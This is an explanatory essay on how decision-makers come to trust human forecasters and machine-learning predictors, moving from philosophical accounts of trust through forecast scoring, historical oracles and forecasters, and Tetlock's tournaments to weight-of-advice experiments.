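# Trust in predictions: how decision-makers rely on human forecasters and on machine-learning predictors

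## What does it mean to trust a prediction?

People who act on predictions have seldom made them. A doctor reads a risk score, a finance minister reads a growth forecast, and a farmer hears when the rains are due. The predictor, whatever produces the prediction, may be a person, a statistical formula or a machine-learning model, which is a program that learns from past data how to make predictions from the facts of a case. The decision-maker, the person or body that has to act, usually cannot check the prediction first and so has to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and statisticians have all studied that decision, but they do not all mean the same thing by "trust".

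In early May, a farmer in Telangana, a state in southern India, knows that the monsoon will probably arrive in June, but not in which week. Seed sown with the first showers may die if a dry spell follows, but a farmer who waits for steady rain loses part of the growing season. Before sowing, the farmer also has to decide how much land to cultivate, which crops to plant, and whether to invest in a business off the farm. *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes a field trial in which farmers in this position received a forecast weeks ahead. The forecast gave 11 to 19 June as the likely start of the monsoon and 20 to 29 June as a likely dry spell.

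Here the farmer is the decision-maker, the predictor is a climate model at the Potsdam Institute in Germany, and the outcome is the date the monsoon rains begin. The farmer has never seen the model. She has her own view of when the monsoon will start, but a University of Chicago account of the research reports that farmers disagree widely about this, so some of them must be wrong. Yet Amir Jina, one of the researchers, told Inter Press Service that few of the farmers they talked to were using any forecast of the local onset to plan their planting.

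### Trust and reliance

If the farmer holds back her seed until the dry spell has passed, she relies on the forecast. Relying on a prediction means letting it change an estimate or a decision, which other people can observe. Trust is an attitude, which nobody can observe directly. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* describes a programme that checked for reliance in stages, asking farmers whether they remembered getting a forecast, whether they understood it, and whether they then changed what they planted or when. Laboratory researchers often measure reliance with a single number, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards what an adviser said.

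Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe machine operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but run out of time to switch it on. Similarly, a farmer may fully believe a forecast but be unable to act on it because he has no money for seed. People can also rely on what they don't trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier imagines customers who no longer trust the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, but who keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go. Reliance doesn't require certainty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Richard Holton's view that to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which a person can do while doubting that it will.

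### Whether anyone can trust a formula

Baier's 1986 article started the modern philosophical argument about what trust adds to reliance. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, she wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers tended to keep "betrayed" and drop the milder "let down". For Baier, trust differs from reliance because when you trust someone, you depend on her goodwill towards you and are vulnerable if it runs out.

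Goodwill proved an unreliable criterion for trust. Patients trust doctors for their professionalism without assuming that the doctors have any particular feelings about them, and a confidence trickster depends on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, replaced goodwill with commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and whose leftovers you eat. You rely on her, but you have no complaint if she brings less one day. You would have one if the two of you had planned to eat together and she had in effect undertaken to bring the food. Hawley's account also makes sense of distrust. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains it as believing that someone has a commitment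 and still not relying on her to meet it. We don't distrust a table for failing to tell the time, because it has no commitment to do so.

On either view, the farmer cannot, strictly speaking, trust a formula, because a formula cannot have goodwill or make promises. She can trust the people who built it and sent out its results. Hawley's version seems to fit this trust better than Baier's, since a research institute can commit itself to careful work without having any feelings about a farmer in Telangana. A forecaster who gives a likely range of dates has not promised to be right, so if the rains come late after an honest forecast, the farmer has just had bad luck. She has a grievance if the institute published the forecast knowing that its model had failed its tests.

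C. Thi Nguyen thinks that this leaves out a kind of trust people do have in things. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes it as relying on a thing while putting its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at each step but keeps testing it, while the same person on a pavement trusts the ground and walks along thinking about something else. Climbers trust ropes in this way, and office workers trust online calendars. When such a thing fails, people feel something sharper than disappointment. Nguyen thinks this is because they had made it part of their own functioning, so its failure resembles a failure of their own memory. In a shorter piece for the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen describes using a shared shopping list and buying whatever is on it without asking who entered it. Nguyen calls such open channels "enormously efficient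 – and dangerous".

Nguyen gives two reasons why trust in an object is not always trust in its manufacturer. A climber who looks at an old rope wants to know whether this rope will hold after years of use, and the maker's good intentions do not settle that. Some machine-learning algorithms also work in ways their own builders do not fully understand, so trust in the builders cannot fully account for trust in the algorithms. On this view, the farmer trusts the formula once she starts to sow by its dates without looking at the sky, whether or not she ought to. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees that people do trust inanimate objects but, as the title indicates, does not recommend it. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust as a basic stance towards people, objects and one's own senses, which comes before the ability to form justified beliefs.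 That may be right about the foundation of belief, but it helps less with a forecast, where the farmer already has beliefs and has to choose among predictors.

Part of this dispute is over what the word "trust" means. Paul Faulkner, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, separates affective trust, which others can betray, from predictive trust, which is reliance plus the belief that the thing relied on will perform as expected. Trust in predictions is mostly of the second kind. Combined with Nguyen's point about questioning, it gives a usable definition of trust as the willingness to depend on a predictor without checking its answer. Affective trust still matters where a person or a company vouches for the prediction and has something to gain.

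### Two working models

Empirical researchers needed something they could measure, and many of them start from one of two models. The older comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They hold that this willingness depends partly on the truster, since some people trust more readily than others, and partly on three qualities that the truster sees in the other party:

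- *Ability* is skill in some particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be a poor choice to send to an important client.
- *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it.
- *Integrity* is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

Suppose a seed merchant tells the farmer that the rains will come early. He may have watched forty monsoons, which is evidence of his ability. He also sells more seed if she believes him, which bears on his benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability alone is not enough for trust. An employee whose boss always punishes people for bringing bad news can predict the boss's reaction, and will keep quiet because of it.

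Their model assumes that the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own. Lee and See adapted it to automated systems, and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Their three bases of trust are performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that), which they match to ability, integrity and benevolence respectively. For the monsoon model, performance is its record of onset dates, process is how it finds early signs of the monsoon, and purpose is forecasting onset over a particular region. A farmer a thousand kilometres away who relied on the Telangana dates would be using the model for a region it wasn't built for, even if its performance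 and process were faultless.

The two lists correspond less closely than they appear to, as Lee and See acknowledge. Automation has no intentions, so benevolence can apply only to its designers or to motives that users imagine in the machine. Trust can also develop in a different order. Between people, it often starts with observed reliability and ends in something like faith, but in one study they review, operators who had read a description of a system's purpose began with faith and learned how predictable the system was later. In another, participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Their trust was more closely related to their decision to hand over control when they believed they were dealing with a machine. When they believed they were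 dealing with a person, how trustworthy they thought they appeared also mattered. A questionnaire about trust in people may therefore not measure quite the same thing when "forecaster" is replaced with "algorithm".

### The grounds people actually use

Both models describe what a decision-maker would want to know. Decision-makers rarely know that much, so they have long relied instead on three grounds for trust.

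The first is the source. Indian farmers have traditionally depended on official forecasts from the India Meteorological Department, which dates from 1875, according to EPIC India's *India's farmers could use better monsoon forecasts*. A farmer can accept such a forecast because of the office that issues it. Similarly, Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the training and regulation behind the role, regardless of the individual's ability.

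People also ask whether a prediction fits their experience, which can help them find errors in a model. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Gelman helped build for *The Economist* to forecast the 2020 US presidential election. Some of the model's ranges for possible results looked implausible to the modellers, which led them to discover flawed assumptions about how opinion in different states moves together. They had already published the forecast, so they had to rebuild the model and explain the changes in public. However, people using the same test would also reject a correct forecast of something that nobody had seen before.

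Intuition is harder to argue with because it comes without a stated reason. Lee and See quote a worker at a plant that had moved its controls to computers. He used to judge the boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and now felt "uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells", but he did not say that the new readings were wrong. Lee and See sort the routes to trust into analytic, analogical (by category and reputation) and affective, which are similar to these three grounds. They argue that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse.

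All this can be reasonable, because people often have nothing better to go on. The farmer cannot compare the forecast with the outcome until it is too late to act on the forecast. She also cannot check any of the four places where Broderick and colleagues say an analysis can fail: the data may not suit the real question, the mathematical model may not capture it, the algorithm may not solve the model, and the code may contain bugs. An expert could check some of these, but the data would still all come from the past, while the decision concerns the future. Human forecasters are not much more transparent, since the merchant with his forty monsoons of experience may be unable to say how he knows.

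### Keeping score

A decision-maker can also judge a predictor by its track record, the scored history of its past predictions, even if she doesn't understand its method. Yes-or-no predictions are simple to score. But good forecasters mostly give probabilities, which a single outcome can hardly refute. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain this week and the week stays dry, the forecast could still be right, because a dry week should follow such forecasts three times in ten.

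Suppose three forecasters, Asha, Bala and Charan, each give the probability of good sowing rain for each of ten weeks. In five weeks the signs look wet, and rain comes in four of them. In the other five the signs look dry, and rain comes in one.

| Forecaster | Forecast in the five wet-looking weeks | Forecast in the five dry-looking weeks | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
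| Bala | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Charan | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability. Asha is calibrated because it rained in four out of five of the weeks she gave an 80% chance of rain, and in one out of five of the weeks she gave 20%. Bala is calibrated too, since it rained in half of the weeks, but his forecasts don't help the farmer choose which weeks to sow in. Charan picked the same weeks as Asha, so they tie at eight correct out of ten, but he is not calibrated because he was certain every time and was wrong twice.

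The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures this. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. Each of Asha's eight good forecasts scores (0.2)² = 0.04 and each of her two bad ones scores (0.8)² = 0.64, for a total of 1.60, or 0.16 per forecast. Charan scores 0 eight times and 1 twice. Bala scores 0.25 every week regardless of the outcome, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. The score therefore rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet weeks from dry ones. Calibration also matters separately to anyone who has to act, because a theorem connects it to good decisions.

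Ten forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy with much confidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% five times will see exactly four of the events happen only about 41% of the time. In roughly a third of such runs all five happen, and she looks too timid. The monsoon forecast raises the same difficulty. J-PAL reports that it was accurate in each of the previous ten years, but correct only about 73% of the time when researchers tested the method on the past fifty years. If 73% is the true rate and the years are independent, ten successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. Perhaps the method suits recent years better, the two figures count "correct" differently, or the streak was partly luck. A careful farmer would plan on the lower number. She also has to interpret the word "likely". The model produces a probability for each possible onset date, and the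 message reduces these to a range, which is easier to understand but leaves unclear whether "likely" means 60% or 90%.

### Appropriate reliance

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a prediction when it is better than one's own judgement and not following it when it is worse. Decision-makers can rely too much, which engineers call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on their automated navigation system. When it malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills relied too little on automatic controllers, rejecting them and losing much of their potential benefit.

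Lee and See also use the word "calibration", but for how well a person's trust matches what a system can do, not for a property of forecasts. Bala's forecasts are calibrated in the statistical sense, but a farmer who trusted him to pick her sowing week would be badly calibrated in Lee and See's sense. They add that trust should be specific. The monsoon model might predict the start of the rains well and the dry spell that follows poorly, and a farmer who accepts or rejects the whole message can't take advantage of that difference. A trusting temperament is also different from gullibility. In one experiment they cite, the people who scored highest on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for the low scorers.

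A single season provides little evidence of whether the farmer relied on a forecast appropriately. She may ignore a good forecast, sow early and still get rain, or follow it and lose the crop. Judging her reliance requires comparing her own estimates with the predictor's over many decisions, with both written down before the outcome is known.

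## How did people decide which prophets and forecasters to believe?

For most of history, hardly anyone wrote predictions down and compared them with what happened. People mostly judged a prediction by its source, whether it was about wars, illnesses and harvests or, later, storms and share prices. They also used experience and intuition, often after the event, when deciding whether the prediction had come true.

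### Asking the gods

At Dodona, in north-western Greece, people put questions to Zeus and the goddess Dione on lead tablets, and about 4,000 of these inquiries survive. According to Eidinow's *Learning to Live with Uncertainty* (2020), most of the people who asked were private individuals, women as well as men, with worries about health, children, marriage, travel or work. A woman called Nikokrateia asked which god she should sacrifice to for relief from a disease. Some people asked about the past, such as whether a spouse had been unfaithful.

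Inquirers usually asked which of two courses of action would be better. The answer was almost impossible to check. If Zeus recommended staying at home rather than making a voyage, and the year went badly, the inquirer never found out how the voyage would have gone.

Cities consulted oracles too. Bowden, in *Classical Athens and the Delphic Oracle*, counts twenty-eight known occasions before 300 BC when Athens consulted Delphi, where a priestess gave the god Apollo's answers. The best documented was in 352 BC. The Athenians wanted to rent out the edges of some land sacred to Demeter and her daughter to pay for repairs to the goddesses' sanctuary, but farming sacred land might offend them.

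Bowden (2018), in *Believing in Oracles*, describes how Athens asked Delphi whether to rent out land or leave it untilled, using a procedure that survives in an inscription. An official had to write the two possible answers on identical sheets of tin, one on each. Another official wrapped each sheet in wool, shook them together in a bronze jug in front of the citizens, and put one into a gold jug and the other into a silver jug. A third official sealed both jugs, and any citizen could add a seal. Three envoys then travelled to Delphi and asked only whether Athens should follow the answer in the gold jug or the one in the silver jug. When they came home, the citizens opened the jugs and learned that the land should stay untilled.

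Nobody at Delphi could have known which jug to favour, and the envoys had no reason to lie about the reply, so the procedure was an excellent safeguard against cheating. But as Bowden points out, it was no more informative than tossing a coin, unless one believed, as the Athenians did, that Apollo could read the tin inside a jug. Many historians have taken the precautions as a sign that Athens distrusted Delphi politically, although *Oracles et grande politique en Grèce ancienne* disputes that reading.

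The priestess's office gave Greeks one reason to believe the oracle at Delphi, and the visit itself gave them others. Envoys sacrificed an animal and walked past treasuries full of gold and silver before they put their question, and many of the citizens waiting in Athens had made the journey themselves or had heard about it from relatives. Failed predictions did little lasting damage to people's trust in divination. When news came in 413 BC that the Athenian expedition to Sicily had perished, citizens were furious with the seers and oracle-collectors who had encouraged them to hope for victory, but they blamed those individuals and went on consulting the gods. The Greeks could explain any failure by saying that people had misread the message or that the gods had chosen not to help. In Greek literature, a king who accuses a seer of fraud always turns out to be wrong.

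Delphi is famous for riddles, which would have made its failures even harder to establish. Barker's *Paging the Oracle* (2006) shows how much the historian Herodotus did to create that reputation, and cites a suggestion that most real answers were fairly plain. *Classical Athens and the Delphic Oracle* (2006), a BMCR review of Bowden's book, reports his view that the priestess replied in simple formulas, such as that it would be "more profitable and better" to do one thing than another. In his account, poets at Delphi turned some of these replies into verse predictions once they knew what had happened. If Bowden is right, the famous verses gave visitors a misleading record of how well the oracle had predicted events.

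In a Greek story, Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, tested seven oracles to see which he could rely on when he was considering an attack on Persia. He sent messengers to ask each oracle, on the hundredth day after they left, what he was doing at that moment. That day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot, and only Delphi described the stew. Croesus then asked Delphi about the war and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked Persia and lost his own empire.

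Crosby (2022) notes in *Croesus at Dodona* that scholars have suspected that Delphi invented the story of Croesus testing the oracles, partly because the list of oracles fits Herodotus's century better than Croesus's. Even if the story is invented, it shows a recognisable mistake. Croesus tested the oracles once, on a question about the present, then trusted the winner on a question about the future and assumed he would understand the answer.

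### Information or agreement

If oracles didn't provide accurate information, people may have valued them for something else. An older generation of scholars thought the men running the shrines rigged the answers, and *Prophecy*, a Publishers Weekly review of a 2026 book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, still mentions bribery at Delphi. The more common view now, which Bowden describes in order to dispute, is that consulting an oracle helped a community settle arguments. On this view, a leader with Apollo's approval did not seem to be acting on his own initiative, and the losing side could give way to a god more easily than to a rival. If things went badly, the responsibility was shared.

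*Why divination?* (Boyer, 2020) offers a psychological explanation of why people might believe diviners. Diviners nearly always show that the verdict is not their own, for example by pointing to how the lots fell or to a mark on a liver. People are therefore less likely to suspect that it serves somebody's interests than they would be with an ordinary statement. When a village has to decide who caused a neighbour's misfortune, any villager who names a culprit may have a grudge, so it is easier for everyone to agree on a verdict that seems to come from nobody.

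People obeyed omens even when doing so harmed them, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to justify their decisions. According to Herodotus, Spartan infantry at the battle of Plataea in 479 BC took heavy losses from Persian arrows while they waited for a sacrificed animal to show favourable signs. The writer Xenophon served with mercenaries who stayed in hostile country for days, short of food, because the entrails of sacrificed animals were unfavourable even for foraging. Soldiers who only wanted a justification would surely have found a better omen sooner. They did keep sacrificing sheep in the hope of one, so perhaps they were not entirely passive in receiving the gods' advice.

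Hong (2025) argues in *Divination* that diviners' clients wanted information, as they said they did. One anthropologist has objected that divination would then be an astonishingly bad way to get it. Hong answers that a method only has to seem to work, which is easier when people report successes more often than failures. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* adds some experimental support. An ineffective practice survived in the laboratory because participants found it plausible, even though it brought them no social benefit. The task was much simpler than divination, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

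The two explanations partly depend on each other. A verdict can end a quarrel only if enough people think it is true, and once people all accept a verdict, they will hear few reasons to doubt it.

### Astrologers and almanacs

A court astrologer had a much smaller audience than the oracle at Delphi, and one angry client could have him killed. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz retells a story about Louis XI, the fifteenth-century king of France. His astrologer predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week, and she did. Louis concluded that the man had either murdered her or was so good at predicting that he was dangerous, and arranged for servants to throw him out of a window at a signal. Before giving it, Louis asked the astrologer how long he himself would live. The astrologer replied, "I will die three days before Your Majesty," and Louis never gave the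 signal.

The story is suspiciously neat, but it shows how someone can act on a prediction without being sure of it. Louis could check the first prediction because it had a date and a clear outcome, although one success was weak evidence of the astrologer's skill. He could test the second only by risking his own life, so even a small chance that the astrologer was right was reason enough not to try.

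In England, printing gave astrology a mass market. The historian Bernard Capp estimates that almanacs, which combined a calendar with predictions about weather, health and politics, sold about 400,000 copies a year in the 1660s. William Lilly, the best-known almanac writer, also saw private clients about lost property, illnesses and marriages. Much of his reputation came from predictions that readers could fit to events later. In 1651 he published a set of unexplained pictures, one showing people fighting a great fire. After London burned in 1666, a parliamentary committee summoned him to ask what he had known. He said he had foreseen a fire but not the year.

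Clear predictions were riskier than vague ones. Several astrologers, including William Lilly, predicted that a solar eclipse in March 1652 would have terrible consequences, and frightened Londoners stayed indoors or left the city. The day passed quietly, and pamphleteers mocked the astrologers, but the almanacs kept selling. For a few pence, a buyer got the prophecies in the same booklet as a reliable calendar of fairs and phases of the moon.

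### Storm warnings and weather prophets

Patrick Murphy's *Weather Almanac* for 1838 named 20 January as probably the coldest day of the winter. The day was bitterly cold, crowds besieged the publisher's shop, and the book ran to forty-five editions. The *Dictionary of National Biography* later reported that Murphy's forecasts for the year were partly right on 168 days and decidedly wrong on 197. It added that the coldest day of an English winter generally falls around 20 January.

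Robert FitzRoy, who had captained the *Beagle* on Charles Darwin's voyage, ran the British government's new meteorological department from 1854. In October 1859 a storm wrecked the steamship *Royal Charter* off Anglesey and killed about 450 people. FitzRoy responded by having coastal stations telegraph their observations to London. In February 1861 he began to telegraph warnings back to ports, where staff hoisted cones and drums to warn ships of likely gales. That summer he began publishing daily weather predictions in the newspapers. He called them "forecasts" to distinguish opinions based on observation and calculation from prophecies.

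Unlike Murphy, FitzRoy had a public office, instruments and a method he could explain. But he was also far more exposed to criticism, because he published forecasts every day under the government's name and anyone could check them against the weather. Murphy needed only one correct forecast a year to be believed. Newspapers mocked FitzRoy's errors, while astrologers and lunar theorists offered predictions months ahead, which he would not attempt.

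After FitzRoy killed himself in 1865, a committee under the scientist Francis Galton compared his forecasts with the weather. It found no good evidence that the daily forecasts were accurate, and they were discontinued. The storm warnings had done better, but the scientists who took over the office thought the warnings lacked a sound theoretical basis and suspended them too, in December 1866. Ports and seafarers objected so strongly that the warnings came back the following year. Newspaper forecasts did not return until 1879.

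The scientists judged the warnings by whether anyone could explain why they should work, while the sailors judged them by whether gales had come when the cones went up. The sailors may well have remembered the hits better than the false alarms, as Murphy's readers had. But they also had reason to accept a fairly poor forecaster, because a false alarm kept them in harbour for a day, while a missed gale could sink the ship.

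### The business forecasters of 1929

By the 1920s, American companies and investors could subscribe to economic forecasts. Roger Babson, who ran one of the largest services from Massachusetts, plotted business activity above and below a line of normal growth. He borrowed Newton's law of action and reaction and expected every boom to bring a slump of equal size. Irving Fisher, a Yale professor and one of the most distinguished economists in the country, had better credentials and based his opinions on a theory of money and prices.

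On 5 September 1929 Babson told a business conference that a stock-market crash was coming. Fisher disagreed, and in mid-October he said that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The crash began about a week later, and Babson became known for predicting it. Fisher lost his fortune and his reputation as a forecaster, although economists still use his theories.

He deserved less credit than he got, because he said in the same speech that he had given the same warning at that time in each of the previous two years. A subscriber who sold everything after the first warning would have watched share prices almost double over the next two years. Most people remembered the warning that came just before the crash. Fisher's line is also remembered because of its timing, but one sentence is weak evidence of anyone's judgement.

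Alfred Cowles, an investor who had followed several forecasting services, tested their record in "Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?" (1933). He examined about 7,500 share recommendations that sixteen services made between 1928 and mid-1932. Following them would have earned an investor about 1.4% a year less than the average share. Twenty-four publications that predicted the market as a whole did worse, as a group, than random guesses. Even the best individual records looked like luck, and Cowles concluded that it was "doubtful" that forecasters could predict the stock market.

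The forecasting services kept their customers. Cowles later said that no number of such studies would make a difference, because people want to believe that somebody really knows.

### Prediction as power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, builds a theory on that wish in her book *Prophecy* (2026). In *The best books on Prophecy*, she told Warburton that people usually go to a seer or an expert out of fear. They are in effect asking someone else to tell them what to do, which gives that person power over them. The book's main thesis, quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), is that "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge."

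Véliz argues that there are no facts about the future, so a prediction is at best an educated guess. She adds that people seldom predict out of mere curiosity. Someone who says that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is telling students not to study computer science, and someone who says that everyone will soon be using a product is trying to sell it. Such predictions act as commands, although they are phrased as descriptions. Unlike predictions about the weather, predictions about people can come true partly because people believe them. Véliz thinks that computer scientists now play the role that oracles and astrologers once did, with statistical models used to decide who gets a loan or a job.

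Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book for The Philosopher, rejects the argument's first step because two and two will still make four tomorrow. A bigger problem is that someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a better guess than her own, not a fact about the afternoon. Véliz more or less accepts this. In an interview on The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, she discusses an app whose 60% forecasts of rain come true 60% of the time, and grants that a guess based on it might be very useful.

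The motive behind a prediction doesn't settle whether it is accurate, either. FitzRoy certainly wanted to influence what captains did, and his cones were close to being commands, but that had no effect on whether a gale came. Motive matters most when there is no other evidence. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), Véliz sensibly advises asking who is making the prediction, who gains if people believe it, and what data lie behind it. She has in mind forecasts such as a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, a question on which nobody can have a track record.

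People seem to believe data-driven models for much the same reasons they believed seers. Few people can follow how either reaches an answer. A credit score, like divination in Boyer's account, doesn't look like anyone's opinion, and a loan officer can point to it much as an Athenian politician could point to the jug. In *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, Boyer similarly says that politicians who claim to be "following the science" are trying to pass on responsibility for a choice. *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, also describes algorithmic forecasts as instruments of authority that can obscure who is accountable.

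Machine-learning models differ from oracles in that their accuracy can be tested. Developers can take several thousand past cases, hide the outcomes, have a model predict each one, and count the errors. They can then test a rival model or a human expert on the same cases. Nobody could do this with the priestess at Delphi, who answered one question at a time and mostly gave advice that had no outcome to compare it with. Such tests were the main argument for formulas when doctors, lenders and parole boards began to adopt them in the twentieth century.

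That reply to Véliz has limits, though. A model that could be scored is no more trustworthy than an oracle until someone scores it and lets the people affected see the result. Scores also do little to answer her best point, which is that a prediction can look accurate because it helped to bring about its own outcome. And a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Human predictions can be scored too, as Murphy and the stock-market services discovered, if they have a date and a definite outcome and someone writes them down. Plenty of modern experts avoided all of that.

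### Scoring the experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed about almost everything. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how this led Tetlock to ask what "expert" could mean in such a field. Events didn't seem to settle the arguments. Hardly anyone had foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union, yet afterwards both liberals and conservatives explained them in ways that fitted their existing views.

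Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and over nearly two decades he collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from them. For most questions, the expert had to say how likely each of three outcomes was, for example that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Earlier forecasters had protected themselves by being vague, by claiming later to have meant something else, or by predicting only what they felt sure of. Tetlock's experts could not do this, because he chose the questions and they had to give a probability for each specified outcome.

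Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In Harford's summary, the experts were barely more accurate than chimpanzees throwing darts, meaning barely better than giving each of the three possible futures the same probability. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts. The experts were also badly calibrated. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen.

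The signs that an editor or a minister would use to choose an expert were nearly useless for predicting accuracy. A doctorate, years of experience and access to secret information made little difference. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. The experts whom journalists contacted most often tended to be slightly less accurate. Tetlock's explanation was that the media like confident people who apply one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs. The better forecasters, whom he called foxes, drew on many ideas, changed their minds and used a lot of qualifications, which made them less appealing on television.

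Expertise can still be useful despite these results. Tetlock asked hard questions, often about events several years ahead, and people consult a specialist on Russia for many things besides the odds of a coup. Even the foxes were only modestly good. But the usual excuse for trusting credentials, that nothing better was available, no longer held, because Tetlock had shown that political forecasts could be scored and that some people consistently scored better than others.

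IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, turned the method into a competition in 2011. Teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world affairs, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, and the organisers calculated Brier scores once the answers were known. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online and won easily. After the first year, the project picked out the top 2% of its forecasters, about sixty people, and called them superforecasters. One was a retired Department of Agriculture employee in Nebraska who was not a recognised expert on world affairs.

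With 2,800 people forecasting, some would have finished near the top by luck, but luck alone would rarely have kept them there in later years. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next. Part of this may have been because the project put them on teams together, and good teammates improve people's forecasts. Either way, someone who wanted a forecast could now choose a forecaster by past scores, without knowing her degrees or employer. Tournaments have since tested AI systems the same way, and Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters on the usual kinds of question.

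Most of the tournament questions resolve within about a year, because the tournament has to end. Someone deciding whether to build a port or sign a thirty-year treaty faces a much harder forecasting problem, so she has to judge for herself how far the skill measured by the tournament scores carries over.

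## How much weight do people give another person's forecast?

Someone who has found a forecaster with good scores usually already has her own view, so she has to decide how far to adjust it towards the forecast. Psychologists have measured how far people adjust since the 1990s, mostly by asking students to estimate things like dates and distances. Most people move their estimates towards the advice, but not as far as they should if they want to be accurate.

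### The judge–advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the standard method, the judge–advisor system, in 1995. The "judge" has nothing to do with courts and is simply the person who makes the final estimate. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version with thirty undergraduates and fifteen questions about the dates of historical events:

1. The judge gives a first estimate. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, a judge might type 1905.
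2. Later, the computer repeats the question and shows the judge an adviser's estimate, perhaps 1830. Yaniv drew these from the answers of fifty earlier students and identified each adviser only by a letter.
3. The judge gives a final estimate. Nobody reveals the right answer, but every final estimate with better than average accuracy earns a small bonus.

The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge has moved:

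weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shopkeeper expects to sell 100 bags of coffee next month, hears a forecast of 140, and settles on 112. She has raised her estimate by 12 bags, out of the 40 that separated it from the forecast, so the weight she gave the forecast is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.30. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the forecast, and 1 that she adopted it fully. If she had moved away from the forecast, to 95, most researchers would have recorded her weight as 0. Recording such cases as 0 inflates the average weight a little, but in Yaniv's experiment over 95% of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice.

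Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Their average error still fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Adding the missing 0.17 to the weight in every answer would have reduced the error by only another one to three years, so most of the benefit came from giving the advice some weight.

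### How far people move

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way towards the advice. The figure was 32% when the experimenter's description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice (such as "a novice"), 37% when the description was neutral (such as "another participant"), and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice (such as an expert or the average of several people's estimates).

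When Bailey and colleagues analysed the likely influences together, only these descriptions had an effect of their own. Payment for accuracy seemed to matter when they looked at it alone, but not once they allowed for the other factors. They found no effect of age, gender or how individualistic the judge's country was. They also found no effect of whether judges had asked for the advice or how many advisers had given it, though few studies had varied either. They left the actual accuracy of the advice out of the combined analysis because they could establish it for only 35% of the results.

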